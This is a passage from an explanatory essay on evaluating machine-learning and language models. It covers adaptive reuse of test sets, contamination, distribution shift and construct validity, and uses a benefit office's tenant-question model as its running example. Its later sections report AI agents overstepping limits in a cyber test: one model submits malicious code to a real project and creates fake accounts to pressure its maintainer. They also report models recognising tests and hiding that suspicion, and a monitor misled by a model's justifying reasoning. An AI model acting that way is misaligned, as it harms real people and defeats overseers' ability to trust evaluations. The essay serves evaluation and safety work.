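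The guarantee weakens if one participant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same problem would arise if three engineers in an office queried the same test set separately and shared what they learned.

### Evidence from real benchmarks

Researchers have built new test sets for old benchmarks to measure the actual effect of reuse, since theory gives only the worst case. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that had been used intensively for nearly ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, drawing pictures from the same sources and giving labellers the original instructions. They assembled 10,000 new test images for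 ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. To explain the drop, Recht and colleagues divided it into three parts:

- the adaptivity gap, due to years of tuning on the old test set
- the distribution gap, due to systematic differences between the old and new images
- the generalisation gap, due to the luck of which new images they drew

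Random variation in sampling could account for only about one point. Separating the other two gaps requires comparing many models. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones. If tuning on the test set were the main cause, they should have lost more, since researchers had built them after more rounds of testing. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the order of the models barely changed.

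Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the lower scores to slightly harder images. When they built a test from only the easiest of their candidate images, the models scored almost the same as they had on the original ImageNet test. This is good news for anyone choosing between models, but much less so for an office that needs a failure rate, because the best CIFAR-10 model's failure rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, in a careful attempt to reproduce the same test.

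Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) looked at over one hundred Kaggle competitions. Participants could test against one set of examples throughout a competition, while a separate set, used only once, decided the final ranking. They compared scores on the two sets and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, October 2026) directly measured how much choosing a model's settings by test score raises its reported accuracy. On each of five benchmarks, the researchers trained eight types of model, each with 30 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate. For each type, they picked one combination by validation score and one by test score, then compared the two on the test set. They repeated this 30 times with new splits of the data, training 36,000 models in all. The table shows the results.

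| Benchmark | Examples available | Inflation, in points | Order of the eight types |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 60,000 | 0.08 to 0.18 | Unchanged |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 9,594 | 0.20 to 0.85 | One neighbouring pair swapped |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 4,076 | 0.99 to 1.58 | One neighbouring pair swapped |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 4,000 | 0.72 to 1.56 | Unchanged |
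| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 2,767 | 1.26 to 2.81 | Unchanged |

The top model stayed the same on all five benchmarks. The inflation was usually smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, but that comparison slightly understates the problem, because variation between runs averages out over repeated experiments, while choosing by test score always raises the result.

The stable order also comes from averages over 30 runs, and most evaluators have only one. Within a single run, choosing every model by test score changed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs on average, depending on the benchmark. Two runs that both used the validation set differed by more, 2.5 to 7.2 pairs. Mixing the two methods distorted the order much more, and 18 of the 40 models overtook a competitor they should have trailed when their settings were chosen by test score and their competitors' by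 validation score.

The random combinations didn't depend on earlier scores, so this experiment measured the effect of picking the best of 30 and hardly tested adaptive reuse. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that search methods guided by earlier results could produce larger gaps.

### Why ordinary reuse often does little harm

One explanation, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who respond only when a new model scores well above the previous best behave as though they were using the Ladder, even on a leaderboard that shows every decimal.

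*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, June 2026) offers another explanation, which is that successful strategies have short descriptions. A recipe such as "this architecture, this optimiser, this batch size" contains too little information to encode the quirks of thousands of test cases. If one of N possible messages fully determines the model, at most N models could result, and the correction for a fixed list applies with k = N.

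To test this, they had an AI agent based on Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, using scores from a validation set. Another agent summarised each successful strategy in a few tokens. A third agent, which had the training data but no access to the validation set or the first agent's code, tried to rebuild the model from the summary. With 32-token summaries, the third agent matched the original performance to within 5% in 38 of 41 cases. One language-modelling strategy could be compressed to 16 tokens and still work, but not to 8.

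They also restricted the feedback so that after each attempt the first agent learned only one bit of information, whether the new model had beaten the previous best. On all eight tasks it did as well as, or slightly better than, an agent that saw full scores. The most useful changes were apparently large enough to detect from that one bit. With up to 50 attempts, seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples, this form of the Ladder gives a margin of 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. With the office's 1,000 questions, the margin for the seventh would be 10.5 points.

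The researchers then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. Rebuilding from a 128-token summary failed in all 38 of these cases, but in only 6 of the other 64. An evaluator could similarly check whether a colleague can reproduce an improvement from the office engineer's two-sentence explanation. If so, the improvement probably isn't due to the particular test questions.

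The explanation is plausible, but the mathematical support for it is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the formula for a 32-token message and 5,000 examples allows an error of almost 20 points, far more than anyone observed. Bertran and colleagues say that the bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. Their overfitting agents also often trained on the validation examples, which is closer to contamination than to the gradual adaptive reuse that the theory describes. Several of the tasks are also well known, so the agents may have encountered some of the data during their own training.

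*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, September 2026) showed that reporting scores on many criteria weakens the Ladder's protection. With one score, the published result changes only when a model sets a new record. With several scores, people can weight them differently, so many more models can be the best for someone, and each new best model reveals something about the test set.

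In the worst case, the test set size needed to track the best score under every weighting of the criteria grows exponentially with the number of criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. Once the number of criteria reaches a modest multiple of log k, the size needed grows as √k, the same as for answering arbitrary adaptive queries. In simulated attacks on four real benchmarks, submissions that exploited detailed feedback ranked first on the reused half of the data but not on the held-out half in 88% to 100% of trials. When the feedback was only a single overall score, this happened in 1% to 76% of trials.

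Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often this problem occurs in ordinary development. The reassuring studies from 2019 can't settle the question, because they concern benchmarks with a single main score, while language models now commonly receive separate scores for many tasks.

The office faces the same choice on a smaller scale. If its engineer sees only the weighted failure rate, with the weights fixed at 80/15/5, the ordinary Ladder applies because there is only one criterion. But a change that lowers routine failures by one point and raises urgent failures by ten would still look like an improvement, because the weighted rate would fall by 0.3 points. The office can show the engineer separate rates on the validation set, where reuse is expected, and keep the separate test-set rates for the final report.

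### Contamination

So far we have assumed that the test examples stay hidden and only the scores are revealed. Contamination occurs when the examples themselves enter the training data, and a model can then score well by remembering the answers.

Even a very small model can outscore a leading one on a benchmark if it is trained on the test set. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models with fewer than 250 million parameters on the public test sets of HELM-lite, a collection of ten language tasks. One of them scored 88.5% on MMLU, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was top of the leaderboard with 80.9%. Another small model, trained on nine of the tasks, averaged 87.9% on those and scored 5.3% on the tenth. Some of that drop may have come from answers in the wrong format. Several of the models scored 0% on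 OpenBookQA, a four-option test where random guessing would score about 25%, so they probably weren't choosing an option at all.

Hasan and colleagues set out to cheat, so their experiment doesn't show how common contamination is. In November 2026, Qin, Xie and colleagues reported stronger evidence about released models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. They gave four publicly available base models a few solved examples followed by a test question, and let each model keep writing after it answered. Some of the models continued with other questions from the same test set.

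The researchers counted an example as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, its options or context, and the reference answer, none of which was in the prompt. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with their reference solutions. One reproduced problem included the original misspelling "examble".

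They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked example marked wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Leaked examples marked wrong | HumanEval problems leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 | 96.3% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 | 73.8% |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 | 9.1% |

The adjustment moved ERNIE from first place to last. The exact reproductions are very strong evidence of contamination, but the adjusted average doesn't estimate ability, because a model might have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. On OpenBookQA, for example, ERNIE's score fell from 98.6% to 14.2%. Since 85.4% of the examples had leaked, the most it could have scored was 14.6%. It correctly answered about 97% of the examples with no detected leak. Either it can answer such questions,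 or it had seen those examples too and didn't reproduce them. The result therefore shows that ERNIE's lead can't be trusted, but it doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

The method can also raise false alarms. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can write the other. All four models "reproduced" 13% to 14% of that test, and Qin and colleagues don't treat this as leakage. A result of zero doesn't prove that the training data was clean either, since a model may have learned from an example that it never reproduces.

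Older detection methods give weaker evidence. A model may have a low loss on the test questions only because they are easy to predict. If it can complete a question from the first half, it may have remembered the ending or guessed it.

### Altered questions as evidence

Another approach is to change familiar tasks and see whether performance falls. Qin and colleagues repeated one such test, MaxxBench, which alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks and updates the reference solutions to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

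These drops alone don't prove contamination. The altered tasks may be harder, or the new checks may contain mistakes. A developer may also have trained the model on many similar tasks without using the test itself, which would make it better at the usual form of a task than at an unusual one. The drops are also uncertain because there are only 89 tasks. If the original and altered results were unrelated, the margin of error on each drop would be 12 or 13 points, though comparing each task with its own altered version should narrow it.

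A model that finished training before the original tasks appeared would make a useful comparison. If it also lost about 14 points, greater difficulty would explain the drops. If it lost only two or three, earlier exposure to the tasks or very similar ones would be a much better explanation.

There is more direct evidence of a leak for Kimi-K3.1-Pro. Terminal-Bench 4.0 grades agents with hidden tests that enforce some rules missing from the instructions. The model's output while solving 63 of the tasks included such a rule in nine, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. One task was to write harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and its instructions gave no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, the list included all four ranges that the hidden test checks.

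A model with general knowledge of music could perhaps guess conventional vocal ranges, and an automatic judge did the counting. But guessing doesn't easily explain a second finding that Qin and colleagues cite from Schaeffer and Räuker. When they edited a task file to contradict a hidden rule, the model kept applying the hidden rule.

### What an evaluator can do

A private test keeps the questions away from people who train models, and the office already has one, because the public's messages aren't on the web. However, nobody outside the office can check the test for wrong reference answers, which is how many of them were found in well-known benchmarks. Staff also share the questions whenever they send them to a model on a supplier's computers, so the contract should forbid the supplier to keep them or train on them. A private test doesn't prevent adaptive reuse, which can happen even when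 people see only the scores.

Fresh questions avoid both problems if they date from after the model's training ended. Their main drawback is the expert time they take. At three minutes per answer, 1,000 answers take 50 hours. The office may also struggle to interpret a change in the score, as Recht and colleagues did with their new images, because this month's messages may be harder than last month's. Running an old, unchanged version of the model on both sets helps to show whether a difference in difficulty explains the change, as long as nobody tuned that version on the earlier questions.

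Altering old questions takes less work than collecting new ones. An expert could change the date on a tenant's letter so that the correct deadline changes too, and a model that had memorised the old answer would get it wrong. Someone has to recheck every reference answer, and the office should include some equally small edits that don't change the answer. As with other specially written questions, the failure rate on altered messages can't replace the 4.9%.

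Limiting queries costs almost no money. The office can allow one test a week, or have a colleague run the Ladder and report only clear improvements. This slows development, and the engineer may abandon a useful change because its benefit was smaller than the step the Ladder requires. Limiting queries does not help if the base model has already seen the questions.

The simplest safeguard is still a final test set that the office opens only once. The ordinary margin of error then applies without a special algorithm, but fewer questions are left for development. If the office reserved 500 of its 1,000 questions, the margin on a failure rate of 4.9% would grow from 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points.

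If the model does badly, the engineer will want to repair it and try again, but the second score on the same 500 questions won't be independent of the first. If the office has to reuse the set, it should reveal only whether each version passed. Five pass-or-fail results can lead the engineer to at most 32 different versions, which widens Hoeffding's margin for the last one from 6.1 points to 8.5. If the engineer reads the model's wrong answers, the 500 questions become part of the validation set, and the office has to draw new ones for the next final test.

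## Predicting behaviour in use from a test score

A final test set that the office opens only once gives an unbiased estimate of the model's failure rate on the questions in last year's archive. But the councillors are paying for answers to next year's questions, and even a perfectly run test can poorly predict how often the model will fail on those.

### Changes in the questions

Imagine that rents rise sharply and many more tenants fall behind. Urgent questions go from 5% of the total to 25%, routine ones fall from 80% to 60%, and appeals stay at 15%. The model is the same and still fails on 3% of routine questions, 10% of appeals and 20% of urgent questions, but its overall failure rate is now

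(0.60 × 0.03) + (0.15 × 0.10) + (0.25 × 0.20) = 0.018 + 0.015 + 0.050 = 0.083

or 8.3%, up from 4.9%. This is a simple case of distribution shift.

The office can correct for the change in the mix of messages without testing the model again, because the experts measured each stratum separately. Staff only have to sort a few hundred recent messages to find the new mix. The margin of error grows from 2.1 to 2.6 percentage points, since more of the estimate now depends on the 100 urgent questions. A simple random sample of 400 would have included only about 20 urgent questions and given a margin of 4.7 points.

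In general, reweighting multiplies the result for each test question x by

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) is how common such questions were in the test and q(x) is how common they are in use. The corrected rate is right only if the model still fails equally often on each kind of question. That can stop being true without anyone noticing. If last year's urgent questions were mostly about stopped payments and this year's are mostly about eviction, the 20% describes the wrong questions. Finer strata would help, but each would contain fewer test questions.

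Reweighting can't deal with kinds of question that were absent from the test, because p(x) is then zero and the ratio is undefined. Suppose the government introduces a grant for heating costs, and 8% of messages are soon about it. If the model does as well as before on the other 92%, its overall failure rate could be anything from 4.5% to 12.5%. Experts can write test questions about the grant in advance, but only real messages will show how often the model fails.

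The correct answers can change as well. If a new law extends the appeal deadline from one month to two, a model that answers "one month" will be wrong on questions it used to get right. It would still pass the old test, so staff have to update the reference answers before they run the test again.

### Equal scores from different models

The engineer trains the model again on the same 5,000 pairs, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. The new version fails on 3 of the 200 routine questions, 10 of the 100 appeals and 44 of the 100 urgent questions. Its weighted failure rate is

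(0.80 × 0.015) + (0.15 × 0.10) + (0.05 × 0.44) = 0.049

which is the same 4.9%. With the new mix of questions, however, it would fail 13.4% of the time instead of 8.3%.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They compare such a procedure to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions.

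A tiny model shows how the seed can decide between the solutions. Let it predict whether a message concerns a court case (1 for yes, 0 for no) from two clues. The clue x₁ is 1 if the message mentions a hearing, and x₂ is 1 if it contains the word "court". The prediction is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In all the data, both clues appear in every message about a court case and in no others. Any two weights that add up to 1 therefore give perfect predictions. Since x₁ always equals x₂, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them keeps its random starting value. If w₁ starts 0.6 above w₂, training ends with w₁ at 0.8 and w₂ at 0.2, and if it starts 0.6 below, the final values are swapped.

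A tenant writes "my hearing is on Friday" without using the word "court". The first version scores the message 0.8 and the second scores it 0.2, so with a cutoff of 0.5 only the first classifies it as a court case. No amount of held-out data of the old kind would distinguish the two versions.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in full-scale systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They kept the training data and the type of model fixed and varied arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The held-out score stayed about the same. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. In every application, the results depended on those arbitrary choices.

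Underspecification differs from a more familiar fault in that its effects vary between training runs. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink with which surgeons had marked suspicious spots. The ink did help to predict the diagnosis in that data, so any model trained to do well on the data would tend to use the ink, and retraining would reproduce the fault. With underspecification, some of the retrained models may be sound, and the engineer can pick one of them. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this needn't reduce ordinary performance.

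These experiments predate today's language models. Two fine-tuned versions of one base model start from the same parameters, so they may differ less than models trained from scratch. The office's engineer can check this by training five versions with different seeds and running the same stress tests on each. But if one seed in five produces a bad version, there is a 33% chance that none of the five is bad, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that the seed doesn't matter. The office also has to test again whenever a supplier replaces the model.

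### What the score measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or property it is said to measure. The experts' verdicts measure how often the model's answers agree with the benefit rules as the experts read them. The councillors probably care more about whether tenants receive the right money and keep their homes. A tenant could get a correct answer, misunderstand its legal language and still miss the deadline.

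In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well the designers of language-model benchmarks ensure that their tests measure what they are meant to. They searched 46,114 conference papers, used keywords and a language model to narrow them to 522, and had 29 experts choose and review the final 445. Of these, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 17.1% drew any of their questions at random, and 12.3% used only data that was easy to get. Just over half of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to.

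The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.52). They also reflect only what the papers report, and some designers may have made checks they didn't write up.

Scores on a sound test can mislead, as one of the review's examples shows. AIME is a mathematics exam taken without calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle. A model's score on it therefore wouldn't predict how the model does on similar problems with large numbers. Bean and colleagues also warn about skills that a test measures by accident. About a fifth of the benchmarks require a specific output format, and a model can fail by producing the right answer in the wrong format. They recommend testing such skills separately.

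Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, ask which conclusions a score can support. They write the relation as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models, A is a set of further assumptions and I is the conclusion. If a test meets the conditions for held-out data given earlier, its score estimates the expected error on the population tested. Anything beyond this needs its own assumptions and its own evidence. They recommend stating the conclusion precisely, listing what it assumes, gathering evidence for and against each assumption, and then narrowing the conclusion to fit.

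The office might want to conclude that staff needn't check routine answers before they go out. That assumes next year's routine questions will resemble last year's, the rules won't change, and the 3% of answers that are wrong will do little damage. If the experts can't be sure the rules will stay the same after April, the office can still drop the checks until then.

Freiesleben and Zezulka use weather forecasting to show why the damage matters. The forecasting model with the best average score is the right choice for a government only if the score reflects the consequences of decisions that depend on the forecasts. They also discuss a contest to predict events in young people's lives. Every model did badly, and some researchers wondered whether such events are unpredictable. Concluding that they are would require ruling out other explanations, such as too little data or missing information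 about the people. For the same reason, the office's 20% failure rate on urgent questions doesn't show that language models can't handle urgent questions.

Benchmarks can be useful for ranking models even when their absolute scores are wrong. Harder questions tend to lower all models' scores but leave their order much the same, as happened on the rebuilt ImageNet test. An engineer who only has to choose among three base models can therefore learn a lot from a benchmark.

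The office can check whether a ranking of two models will hold under a different mix of questions by comparing their failure rates in each stratum. The overall failure rate is a weighted average, so a model that does at least as well as another in every stratum will do at least as well overall under any mix of those strata. Otherwise the order can reverse. A version that fails on 1% of routine questions, 10% of appeals and 30% of urgent ones has a lower overall failure rate than the office's model under the old mix (3.8% against 4.9%) but a higher one under the new mix (9.6% against 8.3%).

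In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) tries to measure how well benchmarks capture the abilities they are meant to test. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together across models, and a statistical model can infer the shared ability behind them. Psychologists do this with human test results. But bigger language models do better at almost everything, so scores on benchmarks that test different abilities also tend to rise together. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary rise together among schoolchildren because both increase with age, and an analyst who didn't know the children's ages might take them for signs of one talent. According to Kearns, methods borrowed from psychology often extract an "ability" that is mostly the model's size.

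Kearns's alternative uses a model's size to help predict its abilities, and those abilities to predict its benchmark scores, with some measurement error. It fits results from a public leaderboard better than the psychologists' approach does, once the number of parameters is taken into account. It also predicts scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than a rival method based on size. This is useful evidence that the inferred abilities are more than artefacts of particular tests. But the method still predicts only benchmark scores, and it works by comparing many models, so it can't help an office that has just one.

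The office could check more directly by phoning 100 randomly chosen tenants a month after they received an answer and asking what they did. If most of those with correct answers met their deadlines, the experts' verdicts are a reasonable measure of what the councillors care about.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model can behave differently when its input looks like a test. The best current evidence of this comes from AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks.

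In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) explains that the attack caused no real-world harm.

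During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the episode in a simulation to find out whether better information would have stopped it (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually acknowledged that an attack would harm a real person once the notes contained about four of these. But when they let it carry on with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

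Mythos 5 would have scored well on a test made up only of questions about right and wrong, but that score would have been a poor predictor of its conduct. Most of the other models showed a similar gap between answers and conduct, though its size depended on the wording. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

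| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
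| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |

The two scores of 0% support different predictions. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked difficult, so it might attempt an easy one. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because an attack was out of bounds, which is more reassuring.

But Anthropic's newer models also recognised the purpose of the exercise much more often. Mythos 5 suggested it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether a model acts as intended) in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at spotting such tests. Anthropic reports that biased reasoning has decreased across its released models over time, which supports the view that they are better behaved, but it also acknowledges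 that tests that predict real-world behaviour are hard to build.

GPT-6 Astra's 32% could instead be too high, because a model that treats everything around it as fake may do things it wouldn't do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take such behaviour seriously. The July incident is a good reason to do so, because Mythos 5 called its target simulated then too, and the target was a real person.

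A rough correction is possible. Let a be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, r₁ its rate of bad behaviour in those runs and r₂ its rate in the others. The test measures

a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

while r₂ is probably the better guide to behaviour in use. If 300 runs produce no bad behaviour, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 1%. But if the model recognised the test in 240 of them and always behaves well when it does, only the other 60 runs are informative, and the limit rises to about 5%.

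Evaluators usually estimate the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test from its written reasoning, which can make the estimate too low. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and found that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, the model suspected a test without saying so in writing. Runs in which the model doesn't recognise the test may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as being shorter.

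The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, which is easy for the benefit office. Its test questions are real messages from the public, so the model has little to distinguish them from the messages it will receive in use. Realistic tests are harder to build for agents, because the evaluator has to create a convincing imitation of the internet, and each new model may be better at recognising the imitation.

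### Inferring safety from an absence of harm

Once a model is in use, its supporters can cite the absence of disasters as evidence that it is safe. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave some weight to such evidence in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. One of its main worries was that Anthropic's alignment assessment might be weaker because the model could recognise when it was being tested.

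How strongly a period without incidents suggests that a model is safe depends on v, the probability that a dangerous model would by now have caused an incident that somebody noticed. If a safe model causes no incidents, their absence multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 1 − v. If the chance of danger was 10% beforehand, it falls to 5.3% when v is 0.5, but only to 9.5% when v is 0.05. For a model that would do harm only in rare circumstances, v is still low after a few weeks, so a lack of incidents by then is very weak evidence of safety.

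The value of v also depends on how well people search. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had left out a set of transcripts. In August, staff came across the missing transcripts while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

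When METR wrote its review in March, an incident involving an early version of the same model had gone unnoticed for about two months. The incident happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict METR's remark about public use, but it shows that an absence of reported incidents can mean nobody has looked in the right place.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. This is much better evidence than the first search, though finding all four is compatible with a search that catches only 47% of such incidents (0.47⁴ is about 0.05). The staff who designed the search also knew what the four looked like.

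Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a more elaborate case that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. (Misalignment is a tendency to pursue aims other than the intended ones.) The case rests on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, a review of the training actually used, and an alignment assessment. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the assessment is weaker evidence, and the experience with earlier models may be too, insofar as it came from similar tests. Because of this shared weakness, the two would then support the conclusion less than two independent arguments would.

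METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), discussed Anthropic's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

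I think their reason matters more than their verdict, because a safety claim that depends on limited capabilities can expire with the next model. 

A good record of use expires in the same way if the new model can do things that the old one couldn't.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so outside reviewers have no agreed standard to apply.

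### Stress tests, limited release and monitoring

The benefit office is in a better position because it can define and count wrong answers. Before release, it can run the three kinds of stress test that D'Amour and colleagues describe. A stratified test compares groups within the ordinary test set, as the office did with urgent questions. A shifted test changes the whole set in one respect, for example by using only messages typed on phones. A contrastive test changes one detail of a single message and compares the two answers, like the invariance tests described earlier.

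The office should set a pass mark for each test before running it and report the results separately, since an average could hide a bad result on evictions behind a good one on phone messages. Each result also needs its own margin of error, which will be wide if the test has only 50 questions.

A limited release then tests the model on real messages while restricting the damage its mistakes can do. If the office receives 10,000 messages a month, a program could pick 500 for the model to answer, and experts could check every answer before it goes out. The program has to pick the messages at random, as was done for the test questions.

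The office can decide in advance to stop if 33 or more of the 500 answers are wrong. There is about a 5% chance of reaching that number if the true failure rate is still 4.9%, and about a 93% chance if the rate has risen to 8.3%. The trial is almost useless for detecting very rare errors, because of the limits worked out earlier. It may also miss changes that come with a full release, since tenants who know that a machine is answering may write differently.

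If the observed rate differs from the prediction, a little arithmetic helps to show why. Write W and p for each stratum's share and failure rate in the test, and W′ and p′ for the same quantities in use. Then

change in failure rate = sum of (W′ − W) × p + sum of W′ × (p′ − p)

The first sum is the effect of the new mix, and the second is the effect of the model doing better or worse within strata. Suppose the mix has changed to 60/15/25 and the urgent failure rate has gone from 20% to 28%. The overall failure rate is then 10.3%, 5.4 points higher than before. The new mix accounts for 3.4 points and the higher urgent failure rate for 2.0. But the trial had only about 125 urgent messages, so the 8-point rise in their failure rate is smaller than its margin of error of about 11 points. The office should check more urgent messages before looking for a cause.

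After full release, experts can't read every answer, so a program has to flag suspicious ones for them. Counting only the failures among flagged answers can seriously underestimate the failure rate, because the program misses some. Say the program flags 300 of the month's 10,000 answers and experts find that 120 of those are wrong, which is 1.2% of all answers. The experts then read a random 500 of the 9,700 unflagged answers and find that 20 of them, or 4%, are wrong. This suggests that about 388 of the unflagged answers are wrong and that the overall failure rate is about 5.1%. The program therefore caught 120 of about 508 failures, or 24%, with a 95% range of roughly 17% to 32%.

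Reading those 800 answers would take about 40 hours at three minutes each. Staff could save time by planting known wrong answers among the ones the program checks and counting how many it flags, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

A monitor that relies on a model's explanations can also be misled by them. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's conclusion that its own monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning appeared to justify what it did. An evaluator can test for this by giving the monitor the same cases with and without the explanations. In the office's case, the monitor should compare the deadline in the answer with the date on the tenant's letter, however convincing the model's account of the rules may be.
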